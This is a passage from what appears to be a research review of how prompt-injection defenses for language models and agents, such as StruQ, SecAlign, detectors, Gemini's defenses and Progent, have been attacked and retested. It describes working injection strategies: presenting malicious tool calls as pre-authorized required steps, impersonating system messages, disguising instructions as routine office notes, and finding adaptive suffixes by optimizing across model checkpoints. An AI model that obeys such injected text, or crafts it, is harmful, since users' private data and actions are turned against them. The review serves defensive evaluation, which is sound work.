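StruQ also tested an attack designed specifically for its own defense. The front end deletes the real markers, so the attack used nine kinds of imitation, such as a misspelled word or a different number of hash signs. It succeeded at most 1% of the time. GCG, which was not designed for StruQ, succeeded more than 50 times as often, so the adaptive attack was weak by the 2019 checks. TAP's results suggested that tailoring the injected text to the user's task might work better. About two thirds of TAP's injected texts fitted the task closely, while the handwritten attacks used the same wording for every task.

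Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, set out to fix a gap in StruQ's training. Sizhe Chen was the lead author of both papers, and David Wagner, who had helped to break ten detectors in 2017, worked on both. StruQ teaches the model which reply to give but never shows it the reply to avoid. A language model can produce so many different replies that making one more likely barely affects the others. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of replies to the same contaminated input x, using a standard method called direct preference optimization:

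$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big),\qquad m=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is a reply to the real instruction and $y_l$ is a reply to the injected one. The margin m measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a model is to give $y_w$ than $y_l$. It is $m_\theta$ for the model in training and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for a copy from before the training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as $m_\theta$ increases relative to $m_{\text{ref}}$. On one Llama model, the average log probability of the unwanted reply $y_l$ fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ.

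SecAlign's threat model gives the attacker white-box access, and Chen and colleagues ran GCG and two other optimized attacks directly on the finished models. With SecAlign, the strongest attack succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% for the same models with StruQ. SecAlign's result is impressive because it was trained only on simple handwritten attacks.

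Chen and colleagues also plotted GCG's loss, which was higher at the end of a run against SecAlign than at the start of a run against StruQ. They took this as a sign of robustness, but GCG would also get stuck if good attack strings existed but its search started too far from them. They did not design an attack specifically for SecAlign to check which explanation was right.

### Instruction Hierarchy and two detectors

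OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy, which it has used in GPT-4o mini, extends the idea behind StruQ to several levels of authority. System instructions take priority over the user's, which take priority over anything a tool returns. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested the method on handwritten injections in web results and tool outputs but did not specify the injections or the users' tasks. The SecAlign paper tested one simple handwritten attack on GPT-4o mini, again with "Print exactly Hacked!", and it succeeded 1% of the time.

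PromptGuard and Attention Tracker try to detect contaminated text. PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small language model fine-tuned on a large collection of attacks to classify text as safe or malicious. Attention Tracker monitors attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of a language model's input influences the processing of the rest. It flags the input when the attention of the model doing the user's task shifts from the user's instruction toward an instruction in the data. Jia and colleagues report that the detectors' designers tested them on existing attacks without adapting any to evade detection.

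### Testing more than one command

Jia and colleagues re-tested all five defenses. They did not include DataSentinel, the secret-key detector that five of the six researchers had built.

They replaced the single command with many combinations of user tasks and injected tasks, and measured the attack success value (ASV):

$$\text{ASV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(p_t,r_t,p_e,r_e)\in T}U\big(f(p_t\,\|\,z\,\|\,p_e),\,r_e\big)$$

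In each combination, $p_t$ is the user's request with its data, $p_e$ is the injected request, and $r_t$ and $r_e$ are their correct answers, which must differ. The attacker chooses z, the text that joins the two requests. The model f receives both requests and z as one input, and U scores its output against the attacker's desired answer. The attack success value (ASV) is a value rather than a rate because outputs on tasks such as summarization can earn partial credit.

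Jia and colleagues used two benchmarks. OpenPromptInjection has 4,900 combinations of seven language tasks, including spam detection and grammar correction. MMLU-PI has 1,000 combinations of multiple-choice exam questions. They also measured absolute utility by scoring the model's answers to ordinary tasks against known correct answers. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with OpenPromptInjection first and MMLU-PI second.

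| Measure | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute utility | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.34 |
| ASV, handwritten attack | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.14 |
| ASV, handwritten attack, adapted | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| ASV, GCG | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.24 / 0.72 |
| ASV, GCG, adapted | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The adapted attacks made the injected request look like a real one by using ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way as the reserved markers. StruQ had tried something similar by hand but had not combined it with GCG.

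The adapted handwritten attack did worse than the original against both SecAlign and the undefended model, so it fails the 2019 check. Jia and colleagues suspect it did worse because it was too long, with about twice as many tokens as the original. The adapted GCG attack did at least as well as ordinary GCG in every case.

Jia and colleagues contrast GCG's 80% success rate against StruQ with an originally reported 4%. That comparison makes StruQ's early results look better than they were. The StruQ paper had reported GCG success rates above 50% on other models, and the SecAlign paper had reported 45% for the strongest optimized attack on the StruQ version of the model Jia and colleagues used. SecAlign's results changed more, since its paper had reported at most 8% on that model.

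More varied tasks are probably only part of the reason. Jia and colleagues had GCG optimize the text before the injected request, while SecAlign's designers had optimized a suffix after it. GCG is also slow, so Jia and colleagues ran it on only 50 combinations from one benchmark and 25 from MMLU-PI, where the difference between 0.72 and 0.88 is four questions.

The low values for the handwritten attack are weak evidence that it still works to some degree, though Jia and colleagues take them as a sign that it does. On an exam question with four options, a model that gets the user's question wrong may by chance pick the letter the attacker wants. StruQ's model got 65% of these questions wrong without any attack. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three letters, about 22% of all its answers would match the attacker's, which is more than the handwritten attack achieved.

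The utility results also differ from the designers' claims. The SecAlign paper reported no loss of quality on this model, based on a win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the defended model's answer to a reference model's. The reference was davinci003, an older OpenAI model that both the defended and the undefended model usually beat. Against the undefended Llama model itself, SecAlign won 36% of comparisons and StruQ 22%, where equal quality would give about 50%. But the loss depends heavily on the starting model. On versions built from Llama 3 before Meta had trained it to follow instructions, the two defenses lowered absolute utility by only 0.03 to 0.05.

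The largest discrepancy is for GPT-4o mini. Jia and colleagues report that the handwritten attack reached an ASV of 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on the other, while SecAlign had reported 1%. SecAlign put the untrusted text in a tool's output, which Instruction Hierarchy gives the lowest priority. Jia and colleagues describe the input as one joined string. If they sent all of it as the user's message, the model had no difference in priority to enforce, and the test would be weak evidence about Instruction Hierarchy itself, though still relevant to developers who build applications that way.

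### Why AUC can mislead

A detector usually gives each text a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of contaminated texts that it misses. Both depend on the threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not. Leaving ties aside, it is the probability that a random contaminated text scores higher than a random clean one:

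$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\big[s(\text{contaminated})>s(\text{clean})\big]$$

Suppose a detector scores ten clean texts between 0.70 and 0.79 and ten contaminated ones in even steps from 0.90 to 0.99. Every contaminated text outscores every clean one, so the AUC is a perfect 1.00 regardless of the threshold. But the detector flags all ten clean texts if the threshold is 0.50, and misses half of the contaminated ones if it is 0.945.

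Jia and colleagues found errors of both kinds when they used the handwritten attack.

| Detector | Benchmark | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| PromptGuard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

PromptGuard caught every attack because it flagged almost everything. If one document in 1,000 is contaminated, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.89 flags about 889 clean documents along with the contaminated one. Attention Tracker's scores perfectly separated attacks from clean texts on MMLU-PI, but it still missed 69% of the attacks because its threshold was wrong for that benchmark.

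AUC can be used to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, and a perfect score means that a good threshold exists for the test data. But finding that threshold takes labelled examples of clean and contaminated text from the same source. A developer may have plenty of clean documents but can't collect the attacks that people will write after the launch.

Jia and colleagues also adapted an attack to Attention Tracker. They used GCG to minimize a loss that combined how strongly the detector flagged the text with how unlikely the model was to give the attacker's answer. When they optimized only the joining text, the false negative rate on OpenPromptInjection rose from 0.00 to 0.66. When they also let GCG rewrite the injected instruction, the rate reached 0.96, apparently because the text no longer looked like an instruction. On MMLU-PI, it reached 1.00 either way. Every text that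 evaded the detector through changes to the joining text also made the model do the attacker's task.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later found nearly the reverse pattern of errors. It tested eight defenses at their default settings on 13 sets of tasks, many with long documents. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, including one that revised its text after each failure. But it also rejected so many clean inputs that average utility without an attack fell from 0.74 to 0.15, and to zero on several sets of long documents. PromptGuard let more clean text through, with a utility of 0.66, but the revising attack succeeded against it 92% of the time.

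Geng and colleagues criticize injected tasks such as "Print exactly Hacked!" because they are unrelated to the surrounding document. Their own injected tasks included phishing links, advertisements and false error messages, each written to suit the document. They measured a 0% attack success rate for both detectors on the older OpenPromptInjection benchmark, so a designer who had used only that benchmark would have had little reason to test further.

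### Auditing a defense with its own training history

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) investigated why GCG got stuck on SecAlign. GCG normally starts from a row of exclamation marks. Against a heavily defended model, no small change to that row seems to improve the attack, so the search has nothing to guide it.

The auditors made GCG's search easier by attacking checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers can save during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, so an early checkpoint is almost as vulnerable as the undefended model. The auditors attacked that checkpoint first, used the resulting suffix as the starting point against the next one, and continued until they reached the finished model. Neighboring checkpoints are so similar that a suffix that works on one usually needs only small changes to work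 on the next.

With the same "Hacked" command, ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across three models, the checkpoint version succeeded up to 96% of the time against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ. Ordinary GCG improved only slightly when Yang and colleagues gave it the same number of steps, so more computation doesn't explain the difference. On another dataset, they used 20 examples, each with a different injected command, and the attack succeeded against SecAlign 80% of the time with checkpoints and 15% without.

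They also looked for one suffix that would work on many inputs, since real attackers seldom know the user's request. The suffix they optimized on ten tasks worked on 75.3% of 198 new ones, while the suffix from ordinary GCG worked on none.

The auditor used the checkpoints to search for an attack, but the attack found is ordinary text that any attacker could place in a document. A designer could object that attackers don't have the checkpoints, so the audit goes beyond the original threat model. This matters less because worst-case robustness depends on whether such a text exists, not on how it was found.

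Yang and colleagues also tested what attackers could do without checkpoints. When a developer has published both the original and the defended model, an attacker can average their weights in different proportions and use the blends as substitutes for checkpoints. Attacks using these blends succeeded on 18 of 20 examples. A suffix made on the SecAlign model worked 63.9% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a newer defended Llama model, without access to its weights. None of the suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen models worked on it.

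Attackers can also look for a better loss instead of a better starting point. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) attacks StruQ and SecAlign with methods that exploit the model's architecture. Narisetty and colleagues report success rates of up to 85–95% on prompts they had not used to develop the attacks.

### Agents and Google's tests of Gemini

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues adapted attacks to eight defenses for agents and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates above 50%.

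Google DeepMind tested its own models in more detail. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants text in an email or calendar event to make Gemini send out private information, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know this information or the earlier conversation. An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working tool call that contains the right data, so the researchers didn't need a judge to interpret the reply.

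The researchers used three automated searches. TAP and a method called Actor-Critic have language models write and improve the attack, while Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more effective. Each search had to produce a single text that worked across many conversations, and the researchers scored it on 500 new ones. Without defenses, at least one search succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and a highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to make.

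Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. They first used attacks made against the undefended model, then searched for new attacks with each defense in place. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model examples of prompt injection | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Mark untrusted text with special tokens (Spotlighting) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
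| Paraphrase untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| End the prompt with a warning not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Reject text with high perplexity | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Ask Gemini to check its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Ask another model whether the response obeys the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Ask another model whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

For two defenses, the fixed attack did better. An evaluator who reported only the adapted result for the check against untrusted text would report a 14.8% attack success rate, although the fixed attack succeeds 68.2% of the time. The adapted attack matched or beat the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and search. Shi and colleagues suspect that the other eight involve something like gradient masking, and cite the 2019 guidance on this point.

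These figures should also be treated as lower bounds because the searches had imperfect loss functions. Actor-Critic compared the probability of the exact malicious tool call with that of a refusal. This penalized harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks, and the average probability could be high even if a token needed to start the call was unlikely. Shi and colleagues tried several alternatives, but none made the search noticeably more efficient. They also used the same three searches throughout, so "adapted" here means that the search could react to the defense. They did not study each defense and design a new attack for it, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020.

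Google added successful attacks, along with safe responses, to Gemini 2.5's training data. The researchers first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks made against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that stopping there would have led them to the wrong conclusion about Gemini 2.5. When they reran TAP on the new model, it succeeded 53.6% of the time through email, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% of the time through the calendar, down from 100%. The training examples had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so most of the protection against TAP did not carry over to the calendar. Beam Search's success rate, however, fell to 4.2% through email and 0% through the calendar.

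Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate through the calendar to 6.2%. But the warning tells the model not to share the user's passport number, which some users do want shared, for example with an airline. Shi and colleagues also think the warning and the classifiers are probably too well suited to this test, because the attacker needs only one extra tool call. An attack spread over several calls might be harder to stop.

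### Rules enforced outside the model

CaMeL and Progent assume that an attacker may fool the model. Ordinary software checks each tool call before it runs, and text in an email cannot make that software change its rules. The evaluator therefore has to find out whether the rules allow something harmful and whether an attacker can influence whoever writes them.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported no successful injections within their threat model on AgentDojo. The designers then attacked CaMeL themselves and found two working side channels, which are ways to leak information without an openly forbidden action. In one, the attacker exploits indirect dependence on private data, and in the other, the attacker triggers an error. The designers exclude attacks that only make the assistant write something misleading.

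Progent reports reducing attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The defense's most obvious weak point is the language model that writes its rules and can loosen them as the agent reads new material. The paper tests attacks on that model, simulating a careless user who approves every change, and reports success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. This is a sensible adaptive test because it targets the one part of Progent that injected text can influence.

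Narisetty and colleagues tried a similar attack on a much weaker agent, the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools based on this kind of defense. Their adapted text presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorized, so that the rule-writing model would allow it.

| Application | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adapted attack |
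|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack's lower average fails the 2019 check, and an attacker who used the better attack for each application would average 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues think the polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey, which outweighed any gain from fooling the rule-writing model. They could have tested this by running the adapted attack on the undefended agent. A success rate well below 25.8% would have shown that the attack was weak even without Progent.

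In the workspace application, the agent read the injected instructions and ignored them even without a defense, so those results can't show whether Progent stops attacks. In the other applications, Progent reduced the fixed attack's average success rate from about 39% to about 6%.

The study shows that Progent blocked most attempts at one familiar attack on this agent, with similar results across three repeated runs. Some of those attacks may have failed because the agent did less overall, since an agent that can't finish its user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's. On Slack, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

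Narisetty and colleagues say the 2.6% figure is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors, but the attack is too weak to show that. They propose a stronger test in which the attacker reaches the goal using only tool calls that the rules already permit, and so doesn't need to fool the rule-writing model.

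## Twelve language model defenses retested in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere published a much broader retest, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them, most of them about 90% of the time or more. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference, but the figures below are from the October 2025 version.

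"The Attacker Moves Second" criticizes most defense designers for testing with either old attacks or a generic optimizer given little compute. It describes this as worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier, when designers at least tried to adapt their attacks to the defense.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, selects the most promising and updates the process that produced them. Both GCG and a person typing into a chat window can follow this loop. Nasr and colleagues present it as a summary of existing methods and claim no new technique. They argue that a defense is not robust if any version of the loop defeats it.

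They used the gradient version, GCG, against only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

The reinforcement learning version trains a language model with no safety training to attack. The model is given the methods section of the paper that describes the defense. In each session it writes five attacks in turn, and after each one it receives the defended system's reply and a score. The best of the five scores becomes the session's score. After 32 sessions on a test case, the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to favor what it wrote in the higher-scoring sessions.

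The search version changes no model weights. It keeps a pool of earlier attack texts, shows a sample of them to Gemini-2.5 Pro with their scores, and asks for eight new ones. The pool is a grid sorted by length and diversity. Each cell keeps only its best text, so the search retains several approaches, such as long, elaborate texts and short, blunt ones. A second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would not show whether a failed attempt had come close. The search could use up to 800 queries per case, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

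The fourth version was a public contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked agents in 40 challenges built from AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks, and could watch each agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the shortest successful attack in each challenge won $200.

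The trained attacker had information about the defense, and the search received feedback such as a filter's confidence score. The contest participants, however, did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They could adapt only by trial and error, so the contest probably understates what informed people could do.

### The results

The table gives the success rate of each attack next to an earlier, weaker result. The earlier result comes either from the defense's designers or from a fixed AgentDojo attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on Gemini-2.5 Pro. In the second case, the new result is for the same model. Nasr and colleagues show the original rate for RPO only in a chart.

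| Type | Defense | Weaker test | New attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Chart only | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 3.8% and 9.8% on two models (designers) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | At most 2% by hand, up to 58% with GCG (designers) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
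| Training | Meta SecAlign | 2% (designers) | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | Search | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% | Search | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | Search | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | Search | 90% |
| Hidden knowledge | DataSentinel | At most 6% missed in most tests (designers) | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
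| Hidden knowledge | MELON | 0% | Search | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues summarize the change as near-zero success rates rising above 90%. That describes Meta SecAlign and MELON well, but not several of the others. StruQ's designers had already reported that GCG succeeded more than half the time. The fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini with no defense, 28% with either Spotlighting or Model Armor, and 26% with PromptGuard, so these defenses did almost nothing even against the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack success rates "as low as 1%" for the prompting defenses, but the 1% comes from Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, which let through only 5% on its own.

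The fixed attack also never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a designer who tested on that model could have reported a perfect score for any defense, even an ineffective one.

The new attack's results also depend on the model. The next table adds the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro, tasks completed | Gemini-2.5 Pro, attack success | GPT-5 Mini, tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, attack success |
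|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 76% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 61% | 56% |

According to Nasr and colleagues, the prompting defenses add no robustness to the undefended model, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. That is about 22 fewer successes in 80 test cases, too many to be chance. They may be right to expect that a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per case, would also break the GPT-5 Mini combinations, but they did not test this.

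### Prompting defenses

Spotlighting uses special tokens to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's request.

The successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, such as a required security check, rather than trying to distract the agent from that task. An agent that gives the user's task higher priority then has more reason to take that step. Contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

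RPO (robust prompt optimization) defends against jailbreaks. Its designers used gradients to find text that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and tuned that text against a set of earlier attacks. One attack that beat it was an ordinary request for help with a work of fiction. Across these three defenses, Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defense.

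### Training defenses

SecAlign trains a model to prefer the answer to the real instruction over the answer to an injected one. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that this training badly hurt the model's performance as an agent. The training examples always had the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty reply. Meta SecAlign fixes this by moving about half of the injections to the beginning of the data, which raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5% on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

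The fixed AgentDojo attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time against that model, and Chen and colleagues also reported good results against GCG. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Its first success took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 on the undefended Llama model, so the training slowed the attack somewhat but barely changed the result.

GCG would not have revealed this. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), a version of GCG adapted to Meta SecAlign succeeded only 2.40% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of simple instructions, although much simpler attacks did well on other data. *Claudini* (2026) reports a 100% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version using better optimizers designed by AI agents.

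Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of all three training defenses by analogy with image classifiers, which never became robust by training on a fixed set of weak attacks but did when new attacks were optimized as training went on. Many of the successful attacks on these defenses impersonated messages from the system, which the training examples had apparently not prepared the models to ignore.

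The explanation fits StruQ and Meta SecAlign better than Circuit Breakers, whose designers tried to prevent harmful output regardless of the attack. Nasr and colleagues report that their trained attacker beat Circuit Breakers every time, but they don't investigate how the attacks got around the rerouted representations.

### Filters and hidden knowledge

Protect AI and PIGuard are small trained classifiers like PromptGuard. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The attacks that passed these filters often read like routine office notes, such as a company policy that every calendar change needs a matching file deletion. Because nothing in such a note is suspicious by itself, a filter could catch it only by also rejecting many genuine notes, and some of these filters already reject too many.

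PIGuard had the best result of the four. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, it stopped 29% of the search attacks, but the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by almost half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filter would still give this protection if someone tuned it to an acceptable false alarm rate. They still think filters are worth having, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

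DataSentinel and MELON failed because an attacker can write text that behaves differently in the hidden test and in the real run.

### People against the search attack

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, and the group usually needed fewer queries than the search.

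The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each case independently, while the search ran only once, without restarts. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's advantage therefore came mostly from its size and variety, and an evaluator who hires a single tester should not expect the same advantage.

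The contest's success rates per submission are a poor guide to how well the defenses work. For four of the five defenses in the contest, the rate was higher with the defense than without it in 16 of 24 settings. With PromptGuard, for example, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on one Gemini model. A filter that only blocks text can't make the agent behind it easier to fool. The scoring may explain the higher rates, since it rewarded participants for resubmitting ever shorter versions of a text that already worked, and each counted as another success.

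Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons from these results. Small static tests mislead, partly because designers often build a defense around the same kinds of attack that appear in the test. Automated attacks can show that a defense is broken, but surviving them is weak evidence that it is robust, and nobody should design a defense just to beat them. People still find attacks that automated methods miss. Automated judges make mistakes that an optimizer will exploit.

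The researchers ran into the last problem themselves when they attacked StruQ. Their trained attacker learned to repeat the target word many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. This exploited a weakness in the scoring and didn't show whether the defense worked, so they checked all their attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies pay people to attack a system and tell them exactly how its defenses work. They ask academics who design defenses to spend some time attacking their own by hand, and to release them in a form that a stranger can easily type into. They base this advice on computer security, where people have always found the best attacks, with software to help them. Image classifiers were the exception, because a few lines of code could attack them better than any human could. The team thinks researchers wrongly expected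 the same of language models.

### Compared with the 2020 study

Two of the fourteen researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 study of thirteen image and speech defenses. Both teams chose defenses that covered a range of ideas and attacked them with known techniques. Both concluded that the fault lay more with the original tests than with the available attacks.

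But the original tests had failed in different ways. Most of the designers in 2020 had built adaptive attacks badly, while many in 2025 had not tried to build one. Showing that the 2025 results were wrong therefore took less ingenuity.

The 2025 study also provides less evidence about peer review, because some of its defenses did not come from conference papers. These include a commercial product and Prompt Sandwiching, a technique recommended in an online tutorial.

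Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the results are harder to compare with each other. They followed each defense's own test procedure where they could, so the 100% for StruQ means a model printed a chosen word, while the 96% for Meta SecAlign means an agent made unauthorized tool calls. The table therefore can't show which defense is better.

For each defense, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed, and they used two only against RPO. A single attack can show that a defense fails. But when that attack falls short, as with PIGuard or GPT-5 Mini, it is weak evidence of how much protection remains, because another attack might have succeeded on the cases the search missed. They would have gotten a better estimate by running both the search and the trained attacker and counting a case as broken if either succeeded.

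The largest loss compared with Tramèr and colleagues' study is that Nasr and colleagues explain less about why each defense failed. They give most defenses a paragraph and an example, whereas Tramèr and colleagues explained how they found each attack. A designer learns that the defense failed, but often not which part of it to change. Nasr and colleagues also did not release their code.

The 2025 retest left out agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, so its twelve-out-of-twelve result covers only defenses that an attacker could hope to beat by fooling a model. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether rules enforced outside the model would withstand a strong, optimized attack.

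### Attackers who had built defenses

Some of the researchers were attacking their own work. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack, is an author of StruQ. Sander Schulhoff, who helped organize the contest, wrote the tutorial page that the study cites for Prompt Sandwiching. David Wagner, who was not on the 2025 team, co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 re-evaluations, which gave advice on adaptive attacks, before working on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign.

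So ignorance of the guidance can't explain the weak tests, at least for these defenses. A more likely explanation is that Wagner's teams used GCG, the standard strong attack on text at the time, which was much weaker than it seemed. The teams were also fairly careful in their claims. Meta SecAlign's designers, for example, called their work an initial step.

The overlap also supports the 2019 advice that independent teams should re-test results, since even experts in breaking defenses had not found the strongest attacks on their own. One advantage is that people who retest their own defenses have no obvious motive to exaggerate the failure. The risk is that the same small group decides how to build and attack defenses, and may overlook the same things in both.

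### A reply from Meta SecAlign's designers

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, two of Meta SecAlign's designers, responded to the retest by developing a new defense with Sitawarin. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept that strong attacks beat Meta SecAlign more than 95% of the time and offer the kind of diagnosis that the retest lacked.

They blame the training attacks, which were weak and fixed, and the loss function. SecAlign's loss compares the model in training with a copy of the undefended model that reads the same contaminated input. But the undefended model usually obeys the injection, so it sets a very low standard. SecPO keeps the formula and lets the undefended copy read the clean input:

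$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big)$$

The margin m measures how much more likely a model is to give the right reply than the attacker's reply. Suppose β is 0.1 and the undefended model has a margin of −50 on the contaminated input and +50 on the clean one. If a model in training is equally likely to give either reply, its margin is 0. Its loss is then only 0.007 under the old formula, so training barely changes it, but 5.007 under the new one, so training continues to push it away from the attacker's reply.

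Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, one language model proposed eight injections per round, the model in training answered them, and another language model judged the answers. After 30 rounds, the best of the 240 injections went into the training data. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then reused the injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

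To test the result, they rebuilt the 2025 search attack, and one of its creators confirmed the reproduction. With up to 800 attempts per case, the attack succeeded on 81.3% of the same 80 AgentDojo cases against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign's training and 8.8% with SecPO. The first two figures support the earlier finding that Meta SecAlign gave almost no protection from this attack. SecPO's model also did about as well as the undefended one on ordinary tasks.

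Its success is a partial exception to the lesson that training on fixed attacks doesn't work. On SEP, a set of simpler instruction-following tasks, the search attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against Qwen with Meta SecAlign's training. Adding the reused injections lowered this to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 13.3%. The training attacks were fixed, but much stronger than the handwritten ones earlier designers had used.

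These results call for caution because the search attack resembles the attack used in training. In both, a language model rewrites injections in response to a judge's feedback. A separately trained reinforcement learning attacker, which works differently, succeeded on only 1.8% of the SEP tasks, but it had ten attempts per task, compared with the search attack's 800. All the AgentDojo figures were also measured with Prompt Sandwiching as an extra layer of defense. Chen and colleagues examined seven AgentDojo attacks that still worked, along with 140 from another benchmark, and found that many presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. The same approach had beaten Prompt Sandwiching in 2025.

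### Other defenses tested since

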